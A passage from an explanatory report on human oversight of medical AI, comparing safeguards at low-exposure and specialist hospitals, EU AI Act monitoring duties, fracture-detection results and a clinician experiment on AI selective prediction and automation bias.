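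Under the EU Act, providers are the obvious choice to pool this information, because deployers must monitor the systems they use and pass relevant information to providers. The Commission must also publish a voluntary template for providers' monitoring plans by 2 September 2027. The template could include results grouped by how many cases of each type a site handles. Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, but at the low-exposure site that would cover only ten cases and an expected 0.4 errors. Hospitals should keep logs for rare case types much longer.

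A site can get its own result sooner by using test cases. In the example, the specialist site catches 28 AI errors a year. If it shared them, small hospitals could test their doctors on real mistakes instead of artificial ones. But 81 test cases would outnumber the small hospital's 20 real cases, so it would have to use them in separate sessions. Errors would be common in those sessions, and doctors would probably catch a larger share of them than in daily work. A good result would therefore be only mildly reassuring, though a poor one would be a clear warning.

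### The case for different safeguards

The main reason to add safeguards at low-exposure sites is fairness to patients. A person taken to the small hospital in the example has 2.3 times the chance of an undetected AI error and usually has no say in where the ambulance goes. Identical safeguards at both sites would leave that gap in place.

Small hospitals also have fewer other ways to catch an error. A doctor at a specialist centre can ask a colleague, and other specialists may look at the same scan later that day. A doctor at a small hospital, who rarely sees such cases, may be the only person on duty who can read the scan, and may not realise that it needs a specialist, as the records of the West Virginia stroke patients suggest.

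Whether an extra check is worthwhile depends on how much it delays treatment. If a remote second reading caught half of the errors that now get through, it would prevent one error for every 71 patients at the low-exposure site and one for every 167 at the specialist site. A delay that harms patients slightly might therefore be acceptable at the first site but not at the second.

### The case against

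Extra safeguards could do harm if they kept small hospitals from using the AI, because the English stroke results suggest that those hospitals may gain most from it. In the example, 2.8% of cases at the low-exposure site would end in error if overseers never overruled correct output. Removing the AI would help only if doctors working alone made mistakes in fewer cases than that, which is unlikely for a condition they rarely see.

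Delay is a serious objection in emergencies. A stroke patient should not wait for a second opinion that is unlikely to change the treatment. Hospitals can partly avoid this delay by having the ambulance crew prepare for the transfer while the specialist looks at the scan.

Specialist sites might also take the policy as permission to relax. Even very experienced radiologists often rated mammograms wrongly when the AI did. At the specialist site in the example, each ten-percentage-point rise in the miss rate would add four undetected errors a year, compared with 0.08 at the small hospital. This is a good reason to keep strong safeguards at specialist sites, but not to deny other sites extra ones.

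Uniform rules are also easier to enforce. An inspector can quickly confirm that a hospital has an AI policy, but applying different rules would require deciding which hospitals count as low-exposure. Any cut-off would be somewhat arbitrary, and a hospital just below it might combine its numbers with a sister site's to escape the extra work. Site-specific rules could also add the most work at the hospitals with the fewest staff. Joyce and colleagues already expect shortages of money and AI expertise to widen the gaps between health systems unless someone plans and pays to prevent it.

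These objections are strongest against rules that restrict small hospitals or leave them to pay for more checks. They are weaker against setting the same minimum safeguards for every site and having a specialist centre or the provider give extra help to sites that rarely see the type of case.

### Setting safeguards by case type or by person

A hospital can have high exposure to one condition and low exposure to another, so a single label for the whole site may be misleading. The AI can also be reliable for one condition and not for another. Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz (2026), in *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, reviewed research on AI that looks for broken bones, mostly on X-rays. Less experienced readers generally gained the most from it, but the benefit also depended on the part of the body:

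| Fracture | Typical result with AI |
|---|---|
| Hip and limbs | Consistent improvement in detection |
| Wrist and ribs | Some improvement, but more false alarms |
| Neck and spine | AI less sensitive than expert readers |

The review did not pool the results statistically, and many of the studies used image sets with more fractures than doctors see in practice. Still, a hospital, whatever its size, could reasonably let a junior doctor rely more on the AI for limb injuries and require expert review or further scans for suspected neck injuries. Glinkowski and colleagues also recommend selective use, guided by the risks for each part of the body.

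The EU AI Act already sets one safeguard by type of use. Before a deployer acts on a match from a remote biometric identification system, at least two competent people must separately confirm it. The rule applies at every site, with exceptions allowed for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

Safeguards could also depend on the person overseeing the AI. A small hospital may employ a doctor who spent the previous ten years at a specialist centre, while a trainee may be alone on the night shift at a specialist centre. Measuring how well each doctor catches AI errors would take far too many cases, but it is much easier to count how many cases of a type each doctor has recently handled.

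Every site can follow one rule that accounts for both the type of case and the doctor's experience with it. For example, a doctor who had handled at least ten cases of that type in the past year could review the AI's output, and any other doctor would send the case to a remote specialist. If 25 doctors shared the cases at the specialist site, each would handle about 40 a year and qualify. If eight doctors shared them at the small hospital, each would handle only two or three, so all 20 cases would go to a remote specialist. Fifty such hospitals would send the specialists about three extra cases a day.

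This rule gives low-exposure sites more protection without anyone having to classify them. It also partly solves the enforcement problem, because an inspector could check every doctor's records against one standard. Its main weakness is that no experiment described so far shows that ten recent cases are enough. In breast screening, minimum reading volumes are linked more clearly to fewer false alarms than to fewer missed cancers. A hospital should treat any such number as a starting point and test whether doctors who meet it catch more AI errors.

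The rule also works only if staff can identify the type of case before they know the diagnosis. They can tell that a patient has a suspected neck injury, but they cannot pick out scans with an unusual bleed that nobody has noticed. The trigger therefore has to be something staff know at the start, such as the patient's complaint, the body part or the kind of scan.

### When the AI withholds its answer

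In another approach, called selective prediction, the AI withholds predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves those decisions to people. Developers often evaluate it by simulation, which assumes that people who know the AI has declined to answer will decide as they would have without the AI.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine American states:

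1. The clinicians read about hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, a severe breathing problem. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease could each be a cause, alone or together, and the clinicians decided whether to treat each one.
2. Each clinician assessed three patients without AI, then six with an AI system that gave a separate prediction for each condition.
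3. For three of those six patients, the researchers had identified at least one potentially harmful prediction. They showed all the predictions to 125 clinicians. The other 134 saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the harmful ones.
4. Clinicians in the second group had to confirm beforehand that the AI might or might not believe the patient had a condition on which it deferred.

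The researchers used the known diagnoses, rather than the AI's own uncertainty, to decide which predictions to withhold. They withheld every wrong prediction, along with a few correct ones to make the process less perfect. A real system would display some of its confident mistakes, so the experiment probably shows selective prediction at close to its best.

For the conditions with potentially harmful predictions, the results were:

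| | No AI | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the rise in unneeded treatment but not the rise in missed treatment. The overall gap between 62% and 55% could be due to chance, but the increase in missed treatments was statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it didn't mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn attention away from the conditions whose predictions were withheld.

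A stricter criterion does not fully explain the pattern, because it should also have reduced unneeded treatments. By the standard formulas, d′ was about 0.7 without AI and 0.4 with predictions withheld, so clinicians may also have become worse at telling who needed treatment. These values are rough, since the researchers estimated each error rate separately and with wide margins of error. All the clinicians assessed their unaided patients first, so tiredness may also have contributed to the later errors.

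The effect seemed to depend on experience with AI. When predictions were withheld, missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among the 181 clinicians who had never used a decision support tool in practice, and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference was due to chance, and the clinicians with experience were also older and more likely to be physicians. Length of medical training made little difference, with missed treatments rising by 11 points among physicians and 10 among nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

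None of these comparisons measured exposure to the case type. Acute respiratory failure is common, and 95% of the participants practised hospital medicine, so the results come from people who knew the problem well. Overseers who rarely see a condition could do worse.

An AI system is likely to be least certain about unusual cases, which are also the ones an inexperienced overseer knows least about. Suppose the system withholds 100 predictions, 60 of which would have been right. If specialists can decide 85 of those cases correctly on their own, withholding the predictions produces 25 more correct decisions than following them would. If doctors at a low-exposure site can decide only 50 correctly, it produces 10 fewer. The numbers are invented, but they show how the same safeguard could help at one hospital and do harm at another.

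At a low-exposure site, the system should therefore send a withheld case to a specialist instead of the local doctor. Escalation would then not depend on the local doctor recognising that the case is difficult. The message on the screen could also name the condition that still needs an assessment, so that the doctor is less likely to mistake a missing result for an all-clear. Neither change would help when the AI is confident and wrong.

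### Matching the safeguard to the cause

The right safeguard also depends on why overseers miss errors. Much of the evidence for the remedies comes from work without modern AI.

| Why an overseer misses the error | Safeguard | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Expects nothing to be wrong | Inserted test cases, or short sessions in which errors are common | Searches of images, mostly without AI |
| Does not know what the condition looks like | Comparison images, or review by a remote specialist | Labelling studies and stroke networks, without AI |
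| Has lost the skill through lack of practice | Unannounced simulator exercises, or practice on recorded cases | Aviation, with automation that follows fixed rules |
| Does not realise that the case needs help | Automatic referral based on the complaint or kind of scan | Inferred from missed calls in stroke networks without AI |
| Trusts the AI too much | Up-to-date figures on its errors for that case type | Inferred from experiments with wrong AI advice |
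| Approves routine actions without reading them | Fewer approval prompts | AI agents, but with no direct evidence yet that people catch more |
| Misses the same cases as the AI | Specialist review of a sample that neither flagged | Inferred from accuracy studies of stroke AI |

Article 14's requirement on automation bias addresses only one of these causes. Low-exposure sites are likely to have several at once, and too few cases to tell which matters most. Automatic review by a specialist is therefore the best first safeguard there, at least for case types that staff can identify at the start, because it does not depend on the local doctor's knowledge, expectations or decision to call for help. The specialist should record an opinion before seeing the AI's result or the local doctor's opinion, so that the hospital gets an independent check and can use the pooled records to see how often each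 was wrong.

Specialist sites see enough AI errors to find out why their doctors miss them. If the doctors catch most errors in a test session but miss many in daily work, more teaching is unlikely to help much, and the hospital should look at expectations, time pressure and trust in the software. If they miss the same errors in both settings, they probably need training on that type of case.
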